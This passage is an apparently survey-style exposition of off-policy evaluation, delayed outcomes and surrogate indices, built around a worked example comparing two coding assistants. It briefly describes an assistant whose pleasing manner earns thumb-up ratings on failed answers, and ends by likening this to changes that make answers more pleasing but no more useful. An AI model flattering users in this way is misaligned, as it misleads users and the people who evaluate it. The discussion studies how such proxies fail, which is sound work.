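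An older approach limits the choice of texts instead. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses lists of answers that people had re-ranked, and defines a policy's value as the chance that its top answer is also the person's favourite. Seven candidate answers make 840 ordered lists of four, but only 35 unordered sets. Weighting the ordered lists is therefore wasteful if a person's preference doesn't depend on the order in which the answers appeared, because the analyst can weight the sets.

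An experiment tested this on 500 prompts with seven answers each. The logging policy was Phi3, a small language model, and the targets were blends of Phi3 and Llama 3. Set weighting had the smallest error for lists of more than two answers, and ordinary IPS had the largest error throughout. The direct method did well for pairs, but mostly because people were nearly evenly split between the top two answers, so a constant guess of 50% would have been close. The experiment was a useful start, but it avoided the token problem by allowing only seven possible answers to each prompt.

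**Features of the output.** Two patches can be informative about each other without being identical. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) replaces the probability of the exact action with the probability of a feature e of that action, so the weight becomes π(e | x) ÷ π₀(e | x). If the old model adds a test to 20% of its patches and the new one to 60%, patches with a test get a weight of 3 and the rest get 0.5.

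The estimate is unbiased only if the action affects the outcome solely through the feature. Here, the new model's patches with tests would have to succeed exactly as often as the old model's, although a better model is largely meant to raise that rate. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call this assumption unrealistic and weaken it by adding an outcome model.

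A richer feature is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Kiyohara and colleagues use each logged sentence as evidence about its neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. A wide neighbourhood keeps the weights small but introduces bias, because it treats sentences as equivalent even when users would react to them differently. Narrowing it reduces the bias but makes the weights large again.

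In simulations with 1,000 prompts, a policy learned this way from 500 rows beat those that standard methods learned from 8,000. A second test used film descriptions from a real language model, though a trained model simulated the users. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline and still clips its ratios at 200.

Relying on similarity of meaning is risky for code, because changing "<" to "<=" barely changes most embeddings of a patch but can determine whether the date function works.

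### OTROPE

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) combines embeddings with the doubly robust formula. The method needs old outputs with human labels, new outputs without labels, and a *judge* made up of one or more language models that scores both sets of outputs. The method never uses the probability of a text. The estimate is the judge's average score on the new outputs plus a weighted average of its errors on the old ones.

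The weights come from *optimal transport*, which finds the way to move one collection of points onto another with the least total movement. The simplest form matches each new output to the nearest labelled old output, and an old output's weight is the share of new outputs matched to it. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version, which gives the most weight to the judge's errors on old outputs that resemble the new model's.

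This works if the old outputs cover the region of the embedding space where the new ones fall and the judge's error changes smoothly across that space. The second condition is weaker than requiring similar outputs to have similar outcomes. Changing "<" to "<=" in a program can change its outcome, for example, but the judge may already account for that. If the judge is accurate everywhere, the weights hardly matter. However, learning from neighbours needs many labels. If the embeddings effectively vary in five dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on labelled data takes 32 times as many labels.

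Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two public collections of human preferences, estimating how often people preferred a model's answer to a rival's. The table gives the average error in percentage points over ten repetitions. The method in the third row corrects the judge by its average error on the old outputs, without any weighting.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers (RewardBench 2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Chatbot Arena) |
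|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Judge with average correction | 10.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 7.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

OTROPE has the smallest error in every column. The IPS and doubly robust methods had to use a classifier to estimate their ratios, which put them at a disadvantage, though most teams would face the same one. On RewardBench 2, OTROPE's error is still 7 to 10 points, about as large as the gap between A and B in the worked example, and it varied a lot between repetitions. A team could use OTROPE there to detect a large difference between two models, but probably not a small one.

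### Running the new model on old prompts

Researchers developed off-policy evaluation for settings where trying a new policy was expensive or dangerous. Running a new language model on the logged contexts is easy, but finding out whether its answers are good is expensive. Landesberg and Narayan therefore generate new answers, score them with a cheap judge, and adjust the scores using a small sample that also has expensive labels. This is the direct method with a judge as the outcome model, and it needs no propensities.

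It put 94% of pairs in the right order, compared with 38% for SNIPS. Adding the weighted correction, which should have made the estimate doubly robust, didn't improve on this. The "expensive labels" were scores from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict a better model's, but not that either set of scores predicts whether users succeed.

The bias now comes from the judge's errors specific to the new model. Landesberg and Narayan check for it by collecting perhaps 50 to 200 expensive labels for each new policy and testing whether the judge's average error is zero. The clone, the larger model and the changed prompt all passed. The deliberately unhelpful model failed because the adjusted judge overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own programs also failed. Because the test checks only the average error,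 a policy can pass even if the judge overrates its answers to novices and underrates its answers to experts.

For the date function, a regenerated patch never enters anyone's repository, so it has no day-30 outcome to use in this check. An analyst can only run tests on the patch or ask a judge to assess it. To get the labels the check needs, the analyst would have to give the new model to some users and wait for the day-30 outcomes.

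### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

It is a mistake to choose whichever of these estimators has the narrowest confidence interval. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, a paper mainly about choosing proxy signals.

One test used a public sample of about 10,000 recommendations from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had shown some users random items and others items chosen by a learning algorithm. Because the algorithm had run on the site, estimates of its click rate could be checked against the observed rate of 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, did not contain that rate. The intervals from the weighted estimators, including the doubly robust one, contained it but were about 20 times wider.

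The wide intervals weren't much use either. They spanned about 0.8 percentage points, nearly twice the click rate, so they could hardly have separated a good policy from a bad one. They did at least make it obvious that the log wasn't enough to tell the two apart.

The same thing happened on a dataset of forest types with seven possible answers, where the direct method's interval was 67.9% to 68.8% and the true value was 72.9%. Intervals about six times as wide contained the true value. In simulations, increasing the log from 500 rows to 50,000 did not shrink the direct method's error. A confidence interval of this kind measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, and a badly specified model can give nearly the same wrong answer on every sample. A better outcome model could remove much of the bias, so Lee and colleagues don't conclude that the direct method is useless.

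The weighted intervals are wide because few logged rows match the target policy's choices. When the logging policy chose evenly among K options and the target policy always picks a single option in each context, only about 1 row in K matches, which is 20% of the log with five options. In Lee and colleagues' test of push notifications, which had about five messages, correctly computed intervals gave no evidence that any candidate beat the policy already in use.

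Landesberg and Narayan found both problems on text. Intervals built from unadjusted judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. The SNIPS intervals contained it about 98% of the time, but the SNIPS estimates were no use for ranking the policies. Allowing for uncertainty in the adjustment of judge scores, and correcting the adjustment's average error, brought the direct method's coverage to about 95%, but only for models that passed the check on the judge.

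### The assumption they all share

All these estimators assume there is no hidden confounder. IPS and SNIPS need this assumption because they treat B's logged tasks as representative of all tasks with the same context. The direct method needs it because it uses B's tasks to predict how B would do on A's. Using embeddings, or judges trained on logged users' outcomes, doesn't remove the need for it. The doubly robust estimator requires only one of its two models, the propensity model or the outcome model, to be correct, but a hidden confounder can make both wrong.

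If developers had picked the model from a menu instead of having a router pick it, and had chosen B mainly for bugs they already half understood, the log could contain exactly the same 800 and 200 rows. An analyst would estimate the same propensities and get the same weights, averaging 1, with the same effective sample size of 246. IPS, SNIPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator would all give 69%, even if B's success rate on all developers' bugs were well below A's.

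## Outcomes that have not arrived yet

Off-policy estimators need an outcome in every row they use, but the newest rows of a log don't have one yet. Suppose a fix counts as a success if the person who reported the bug confirms within 30 days that it works. A confirmation can arrive on any of those days, and nobody reports that they will never confirm. On day 7, an unconfirmed fix may therefore be a failure or a late success. Statisticians call its outcome *censored*, because the analyst knows only that any success will take longer than seven days.

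With 1,000 requests per model and the same true success rates as before, the log on day 7 could look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual successes | 600 | 700 |
| Share of them confirmed by day 7 | 50% | 40% |
| Success rate in the log on day 7 | 30% | 28% |
| Rate divided by the share confirmed | 60% | 70% |

Both models have had the same seven days, but the log still puts them in the wrong order because B's confirmations take longer. If p is the eventual success rate and F(e) is the share of successes that arrive within e days, then

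observed rate at age e = p × F(e).

F is the *delay distribution*, and each model needs its own. Dividing both rates by a pooled 45% would give 67% and 62%, which still puts the models in the wrong order. A small error in F can also lead to the wrong choice. If the team believed 47% of B's successes had arrived, it would put B just below 60% and choose A. Even with the right shares, the standard error of the gap between the models is about 4.6 points on day 7, compared with 2.1 on day 30.

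We can't estimate F from seven-day-old rows alone. A 30% confirmation rate could mean that 60% of fixes succeed and half of those successes have been confirmed, or that 30% succeed and all have been confirmed. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) lists this problem, called *identifiability*, as one of the two main difficulties when options have different delays. Estimating F requires older rows or an assumption about its shape.

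If success means that the code still works on day 30, the error is in the opposite direction, because failures show up early and successes are certain only at the end. A log containing half of A's failures and 80% of B's would show success rates of 80% and 76%, both too high. The same division corrects this when applied to the failures. Some outcomes can also reverse. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) covers purchases that customers later return, with one delay before the sale and another before the refund. A confirmed fix that someone reopens on day 20 has the same structure.

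### Waiting for a fixed window

The simplest method is to use only requests that are at least 30 days old. This doesn't require F, but it assumes that last month's requests resemble today's.

Waiting for outcomes also shortens the time in which they are useful. If a company replaces its model every 42 days and wants results before the replacement, a 30-day wait leaves only the requests from the first 12 days, or 29% of the total. A 7-day wait leaves 83%, but misses many late successes. By the time a full set of outcomes is ready, the model may have been replaced. Advertising has the same problem over shorter periods. *Personalized Interpolation* (2025) says that a model that waits seven days for complete data may already be obsolete for predicting purchases in that period. Twitter trained its advertising models continuously because click rates shifted with events and new campaigns, according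 to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019).

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, simulated the effect of waiting longer for outcomes within a fixed collection period. Longer waits made labels more accurate but left fewer of them. The classifier's excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero at an intermediate wait, then rose again with longer waits. Gaikwad built both effects into the simulation, so a team can't use the result to decide how long to wait.

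A second experiment used about 16 million ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo. With a short window, a classifier that counted every missing purchase as a failure scored about 2 points lower on AUC (the chance of ranking a random buyer above a random non-buyer) than one trained on the final outcomes. The gap was gone with a 30-day window. Waiting longer could only help in this experiment because the dataset was complete and did not become outdated.

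### Modelling success and delay together

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting two models at once, one for whether a click ever leads to a purchase and one for how long the purchase takes. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the details. The success model is a logistic regression that gives each row a probability p. The delay model is an exponential distribution, in which outstanding successes arrive at a constant daily rate λ. Each row then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood:

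- a success after d days: p × λ × exp(−λd)
- nothing after e days: (1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)

If no success has been recorded, either the request will never succeed or its success is late, and the second term adds the probabilities of these two cases. For a new request, the term equals 1, so the row has no influence. As the row ages, the term approaches 1 − p, the contribution of an ordinary failure.

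The fitting procedure searches for the p and λ that make the whole log most probable. A common method is *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between computing each pending request's chance of succeeding later, p(1 − F) ÷ (1 − pF), and refitting both models using those chances as partial labels. On day 7 the chance is 43% for one of A's pending requests and 58% for one of B's, so counting B's pending requests as failures would mislabel most of them.

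Safari and colleagues assume, among other things, that success rates stay constant over time, that a success never reverses, and that few successes arrive after the window closes. They also assume an exponential curve, which can badly distort the estimate of the final success rate. Suppose 20% of A's fixes are confirmed by day 3 and 30% by day 7. The exponential curve through those two points levels off at about 35%. But confirmations could keep arriving slowly and reach 60% by day 30, and the early data can't rule that out.

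Real delays are often irregular. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, report that delays in Google's advertising data differ between advertisers, have long tails and change over time. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the assumption that delays follow a distribution of a particular shape, but needs enough data to learn the shape.

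The joint model can also be hard to fit. When Safari and colleagues tried it on Criteo's data, it often failed to converge, especially in the first two weeks, and performed poorly even after they removed the worst fits. Their alternative, which resembles the division in the table, first fits an ordinary regression that treats missing purchases as failures. It then estimates the share of purchases that should have arrived and adjusts the regression to match. This was more accurate and about 21 times faster. The version that assumed exponential delays did at least as well as a more flexible one, although the observed delays did not look exponential.

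### Reweighting provisional negatives

A *provisional negative* is a row that the log counts as a failure for now. Instead of modelling the delay inside the likelihood, an analyst can keep these labels and change how much each row counts. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes such a method by Yasui and colleagues. The weights that restore the true balance are

- 1 ÷ F for a recorded success
- (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pF) for a provisional negative.

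On day 7, each of A's 300 recorded successes counts as 2 and each of its 700 provisional negatives counts as 0.57, which gives 600 successes and 400 failures. B's weights are 2.5 and 0.42, which give 700 successes and 300 failures.

The weights depend on p, which the analyst is trying to estimate, so she has to learn the weights from past data. She picks an earlier date, hides everything that arrived after it, and trains a model to predict which provisional negatives later became successes. This works if delays haven't changed since then. A model released last week has no earlier date to use, and using the old model's delays can give the wrong answer. For example, using A's share of 50% for B would put B at 56%, below A.

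*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes how some systems that train continuously record every request as a negative at once, then add a positive duplicate if a success arrives later. For A, 1,000 requests eventually produce 1,000 negatives and 600 positives, so the raw positive share is 37.5%. Dividing positives by negatives recovers the 60% success rate, but only after the duplicates have arrived.

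### Survival curves

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients join a trial at different times. The *Kaplan–Meier* method uses each row for as long as it has been observed. For each day, it computes the share of rows that succeed that day, among those still pending and old enough to have reached it. Multiplying the daily shares that don't succeed, up to a given day, gives the chance that a row is still pending after that day.

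For A, 70% of requests are still pending after day 7. Among older requests that were pending then, 43% succeed by day 30. The estimated success rate is therefore 1 − 0.70 × 0.57, or 60%. This method doesn't require an exponential curve, and recent requests improve the estimate for the first week. But some requests must be at least 30 days old, and a request's age must not be related to its chance of success or its delay. A week after B's release, the method can estimate B's success rate only through day 7.

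### Bandits with delayed rewards

A *bandit* algorithm chooses which option each user gets and shifts traffic towards the options that do well. Delays distort its estimates just as they distort an analyst's, and its early mistakes also determine what data it collects next. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) points out that if failures arrive faster than successes, the observed rewards are biased towards failure.

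Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, correct for this by dividing successes by the share expected to have arrived, which requires a known delay distribution. Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, drop that requirement. Their algorithm ignores any success that takes longer than m rounds, where a round is one decision. It estimates each option's success rate multiplied by τ, the share of successes that arrive within m rounds. The algorithm does not need τ, because multiplying every option's success rate by the same number does not change which option is best.

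This assumes that the delay is independent of the option. With a seven-day cut-off, τ is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the algorithm would settle on A no matter how long it ran. If the assumption holds, a longer cut-off counts more successes but adds uncertainty about recent decisions. Vernade and colleagues suggest twice the average delay, which guarantees that at least half of the successes count.

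*Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) instead builds a model of eventual success and delay into *Thompson sampling*, a bandit method that randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option, given the data so far, and picks the option with the highest draw. The correction for different delays is only as accurate as the model's estimates of them.

### Impatient Bandits

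Users often leave evidence about an outcome before it arrives, and none of these methods use it. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses such evidence to recommend podcasts on Spotify. The outcome is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Nobody knows the total until day 60, but each day's listening narrows it down.

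The algorithm uses older shows with complete records to estimate a *prior*, a probability distribution over the 60 daily listening rates of a typical new show. The prior includes how strongly early days predict later ones. When some listeners to a new show have reached day 5 and others day 12, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates for all 60 days. The goal is still a good 60-day outcome, and the early data help predict it. Thompson sampling then chooses what to recommend and accounts for the remaining uncertainty, which keeps the algorithm from settling on a show too soon.

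How much this helps depends on how well early listening predicts the total. If a show's early and final averages have a correlation of 0.8, early data from a very large number of listeners would reduce the standard deviation of the belief to 60% of its starting value. Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound on the algorithm's *regret*, its shortfall compared with always recommending the best show, shrinks by the same factor.

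The progressive algorithm was tested in simulations that replayed real listening records for 200 shows. It was compared with one algorithm that waited the full 60 days for each outcome and another that only checked whether listeners came back on day two. The waiting algorithm did about as badly as the day-two algorithm until day 60, when it began to improve. The day-two algorithm kept making poor recommendations throughout. The progressive algorithm did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that saw all outcomes immediately. When a new show replaced an old one every day, the progressive algorithm had less than half the regret of either the waiting or the day-two algorithm.

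Most of the benefit came from the prior. With an uninformative prior, the progressive algorithm did about as badly as waiting. This is a problem for an AI company, which may have only a few past models to learn from, and those may be poor guides to the next one.

Spotify also ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. The control system learned only from completed 60-day records and gave newer shows a generic score. For recently released shows, using partial records raised discoveries per recommendation by nearly 30% and days of listening by over 50%. Across all shows, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. The tested system always ranked shows by its best estimate and never deliberately explored, so the experiment supports updating beliefs from partial outcomes but didn't test the bandit.

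### Users who put off acting

An assistant's outcome has an extra source of delay, because a fix can't work until someone applies it. A developer who is still holding a patch for code review on day 7 looks the same as one whose patch failed. If one assistant writes longer patches that people put off reading, it will look worse than another even if its patches work just as quickly once applied.

The delay can also come entirely from the users. Suppose 80% of successes among prompt users arrive by day 7, and 20% among users who postpone. If A's successes are split evenly between the two groups, half will have arrived by then. If two thirds of B's successes come from postponers, only 40% will have arrived. These shares match the table, although neither model's patches are slower for either kind of user.

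An analyst with older rows for B can correct its average without knowing who postpones, as long as the mix of users stays the same. The correction fails if she estimates the delays from early users who act promptly and applies them to later users who postpone. Logging when each user acts helps her notice such a change. But if she starts the 30-day clock at that point and drops everyone who hasn't acted, she estimates success among people who act rather than B's value across everyone assigned to it.

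In *Uplift Modeling with Delayed Feedback*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues model treatments that can change both whether an outcome happens and how soon. They fit separate success and delay models for each treatment, and prove that they can recover the effect on eventual success under three main conditions. First, the logged context must include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and either the outcome or its delay. Second, how long the analyst has followed a user must be unrelated to the user's treatment, outcome and delay. Third, the analyst must have followed some users for longer than the longest delay.

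With stronger assumptions, Zheng and colleagues can also estimate how much sooner one treatment brings success to people who would succeed under either. For a developer whose bug both models would fix, that may be the only difference that matters. But if postponers tend to pick B from the menu and the log doesn't identify them, the first condition fails. Waiting the full 30 days would then capture the late successes, but the two models would still have served different kinds of people.

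## Predicting late outcomes from early signals

Delay models work only once some of a new model's successes have been observed. Three days after a release, a team may have almost none, but it does have ratings, edits and test results. It probably also has months of older requests with both these early signals and the 30-day outcome. It can use those requests to learn how the signals relate to the outcome and predict the outcomes that are still missing.

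### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the standard version of this method. A *surrogate* is an early measurement S that stands in for a late outcome Y. The old data must contain contexts, signals and outcomes, but need not show which model answered. The new experiment contains contexts, signals and the model that chance assigned, but no outcomes. The analyst then takes three steps:

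1. Fit m(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x] on the old data. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Compute m for every request in the new experiment.
3. Compare the average of m between the models.

Suppose the only signal is whether a project's tests pass within a day of the fix. In the old data, 85% of fixes that passed still worked on day 30, compared with 10% of the rest. In the new experiment, two thirds of A's fixes and four fifths of B's pass. The index is 2/3 × 85% + 1/3 × 10% = 60% for A and 4/5 × 85% + 1/5 × 10% = 70% for B. These are the true day-30 success rates, and they are available 29 days earlier.

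The index also measures the gap more precisely than the outcomes themselves do. With 1,000 requests per model, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points with the index, compared with 2.1 points with the day-30 outcomes (this ignores any error in the 85% and the 10%). The index is more precise because it leaves out the part of the outcome that the signals don't explain, which is only safe if the choice of model doesn't affect that part.

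Besides random assignment, the method requires two conditions. *Surrogacy* means that, among requests with the same signals and context, the outcome does not depend on which model answered. *Comparability* means that the same signals and context predict the same outcome in the old data and the new experiment.

Surrogacy requires that the model affect the outcome only through the signals. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that it also requires that no unmeasured trait influence both the signals and the outcome. An assistant can therefore make the method fail in three ways, and the two datasets can't reveal any of them because neither records both which model was used and the outcome.

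### Nine years of employment from eighteen months of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients that began in California in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, a randomised trial gave 4,405 people access to the programme and denied it to 1,040. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid Riverside's long-term outcomes and learned the index from 13,725 people at three other sites, without using data on who had been in the programme there.

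| Quarters of data used | Early employment effect, taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 (all nine years) | 6.4 | 5.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within half a point of the true effect, while the raw early effect was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefit later faded. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in standard errors. One quarter of data was far too little because most of the effect hadn't yet appeared in the signals.

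Because they had the hidden data, they could also check the conditions. Among Riverside people with the same six quarters of signals, employment was only 0.4 points higher for those in the programme, which is well within chance. With only one quarter of signals, the difference was 5.2 points. Comparability failed, because employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same signals and background, a difference too large to be chance. The index probably still worked because a shift that applies equally to everyone cancels out when you subtract one group's result from the other's.

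The estimate depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

Later tests at companies are also encouraging. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day indexes with measured 63-day effects in 200 Netflix experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the index performs, because it includes cases where neither finds a statistically significant effect. The index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day evidence.

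*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide how to treat a company's subscribers. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on the true long-term outcome. A policy that maximised one to six months of revenue did not perform detectably better than the existing policy.

### How an assistant breaks the conditions

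**Effects that bypass the signals.** In the earlier example, A's pleasing manner earns it a thumbs-up on half of its failures. If the old data come from A, 73% of answers with a thumbs-up succeeded, as did 23% of those with a thumbs-down. B gets a thumbs-up 69% of the time, so its index is 0.69 × 73% + 0.31 × 23%, or 57.5%. This places B 2.5 points behind A when it is really ten points ahead. B succeeds on 91% of its answers that get a thumbs-up, but A's old data could not show that.

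Adding signals helps if they cover more of the ways a model affects the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which raises clicks without raising interest in the product. An index that also included time spent on the seller's website would be less misleading. For code, test results would catch some of the failures that thumbs ratings miss, but not a date function that breaks when the clocks change, unless somebody had written a test for that.

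**Hidden traits.** Suppose half of all fixes come from experts and half from novices. Experts' fixes succeed 80% of the time, and experts commit them within an hour 80% of the time. For novices, the figures are 40% and 20%. Committing quickly doesn't affect whether a fix works. In the old data, 72% of quickly committed fixes succeed and 48% of the others, only because experts commit quickly more often. A new version then adds a prominent "commit" button, and everybody commits within the hour. The index rises from 60% to 72%, but the success rate stays at 60%.

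Randomising the new experiment doesn't prevent this, because the confounding is in the old data. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes surrogate-based estimates too large. This confounding is hard to rule out, and in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), industry researchers Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues broadly expected it on their own platforms, where people with more free time are more active both this week and next year.

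**Signals whose meaning changes.** If a company moves its thumbs buttons from under each answer to the end of the session, a thumb no longer measures the same thing. Users may also become stricter as models improve. A uniform change can cancel out in a comparison, as it seems to have done in Riverside, but a change in how strongly the signal predicts the outcome does not. Suppose coding agents start to write the tests as well as the fixes, and passing now raises the chance of success from 35% to 60% instead of from 10% to 85%. The old index would still show B ahead by ten points, when its real lead would be about 3.3 points.

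Early signals also can't capture the effect of answers the model gives after the early window closes, which can affect outcomes such as whether a user is still active in six months. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Hands Make Light Work* that people in many experiments keep receiving the new version after that window.

### Long-term off-policy evaluation

If some late outcomes are available for each option, there is no need to assume that the signals carry everything. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the expected outcome into two parts:

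E[Y | x, a, s] = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s).

The first part, g, is what the signals predict whatever the action was. The second, h, is what the action adds beyond the signals, and surrogacy amounts to assuming that h is zero. Their estimator reweights the log by how often the target policy would produce each *signal*, and uses a fitted model ĥ for the rest:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { [π(sᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π₀(sᵢ | xᵢ)] × (yᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) + ĥ(xᵢ, π) }.

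The last term averages ĥ over the actions and signals that the target policy would produce.

In the earlier example, the router sent 80% of tasks to A, and the target policy sends 90% to B. Thumbs-ups make up 73% of the log and would make up 69.5% under the target policy, so the weights are 0.95 for a thumbs-up and 1.13 for a thumbs-down, instead of 0.125 for A's tasks and 4.5 for B's. The effective sample size rises from 246 to about 994. With ĥ set to zero, the estimate is 60%, well below the true 69%. The estimate is 69% if ĥ includes the difference between A and B, which is that the expected outcome after a thumbs-up is 18 points higher for B, while after a thumbs-down it is about the same for both.

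The effective sample size overstates the gain here, because those 18 points have to come from B's 200 logged tasks. But ĥ has to meet a weaker requirement than a full outcome model. Saito and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased if either surrogacy holds or ĥ gets the *differences* between actions right among cases with the same context and signals, so an error that is the same for A and B doesn't bias the estimate.

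One test of the method used three recommendation policies that a music-streaming service had run for three weeks with about four million users. The signals came from the first week, and the outcome was streaming in the third. The doubly robust estimator's squared error was 9% to 15% larger than the new method's, and the surrogate approach's was 11% to 19% larger. The gains are modest, and three weeks isn't very long. In simulations with a moderate violation of surrogacy and 1,000 rows, the new method's squared error was 71% lower than the surrogate approach's.

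Saito and colleagues still assume comparability. Their method also suits a new router better than a new model, because fitting ĥ requires late outcomes from every model the router might choose. A model released last week has no late outcomes yet.

### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

In the *surrogate paradox*, a change makes outcomes worse even though it improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes. Lee and colleagues built a simple example with five options, or *arms*, whose true success rates ranged from 10% to 30%. The proxy was each user's actual outcome plus noise and a bonus that depended on the arm and was largest for the worst one.

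The proxy had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome across users, because it included the outcome, but the correlation between average proxy and average outcome across arms was −1.0. A policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst arm every time and got a success rate of 10%, half the 20% that choosing at random would have given.

Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which the bonuses favoured the better arms. In that version, the correlation across users was +0.80, and maximising the proxy selected the best arm. An analyst who looked only at the correlations across users, 0.77 in the earlier version and 0.80 in this one, could not have known that the first proxy was very bad for choosing an arm and the second very good.

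*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Within each arm, a higher signal must go with a better outcome. The new treatment must shift the whole distribution of signals upwards. Among people with the same signal, those who got the new treatment must do at least as well as those who didn't. If we treat A as the new model in the thumbs example, it meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because 73% of its thumbs-ups are followed by a good outcome, compared with 91% of B's. A team can check the second condition early, but the first and third depend on the new model's late outcomes.

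The bonuses in that simulation were artificial, so Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox on the forest-type data by giving rare types more weight in training, a common remedy for unbalanced data. Each of the seven forest types was an arm, a correct label was a success, and the proxy was a classifier's confidence. As the weight on rare types grew, the classifier became more confident in types that were rarely the right answer.

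Without reweighting, choosing the most confident label was 50% more accurate than always giving the single best answer. It was 27% less accurate at the third of five weight settings and 83% less accurate at the fifth. Over the same range, the correlation across arms fell from +1.0 to −0.82, turning negative while the correlation across individual cases was still slightly positive. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence for checking the correlation across arms. That seems right, but the check would not have caught the problem early, because the correlation was still +0.21 at the third setting, where choosing the most confident label was already less accurate.

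### Rare signals and a real deployment

A proxy can favour the right action and still be too rare to learn from quickly. Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that favoured the same best arm, one observed on every event and the other on only 10% of events. Trained on the full log, both led to the optimal policy, so an offline estimate would show no difference between them. When the researchers replayed the log step by step, as a bandit would have received it, the policy trained on the frequent signal was at one stage 50 percentage points ahead. The rare signal was missing at random in this test, so the gap came from the number of observations alone. An assistant whose users seldom give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would learn slowly from those ratings even if every one were accurate.

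They applied both checks to a marketplace that chose among about five push notifications to raise purchases or bookings within 30 days. The system's reward, a same-day signal, was positively correlated with conversion across users, but its correlation across messages was about −0.8, and measuring it over a longer window reversed the sign. With five messages this is weak evidence, because a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur about once in 15 tries even if the two rankings were unrelated.

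The team then ran a new test with a reward chosen using these checks, keeping a random 10% of traffic. On that traffic, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Adding a measure of user sessions roughly tripled the share of users who gave any signal, without changing which messages the policy favoured.

The business result was null. Among the users who made most of the purchases, the five messages worked about equally well, so no reward could have gained much by choosing among them. This similarity also makes the 25-day ranking unreliable. The trained policy did beat random assignment in one group where the messages differed, but this was an exploratory subgroup finding. The team also did not randomise the reward itself, which would have directly tested whether the chosen reward was better than the old one. The deployment therefore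 illustrates how the checks work, but the evidence for them comes from the simulations and the forest data.

### Checking a proxy against past experiments

The practical way to test a proxy is to check whether it moved in the same direction as the late outcome in past experiments that ran long enough to measure both. At Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. The exceptions were mostly changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation and pricing. When Facebook switched off filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is probably a change that makes answers more pleasing but no more useful.

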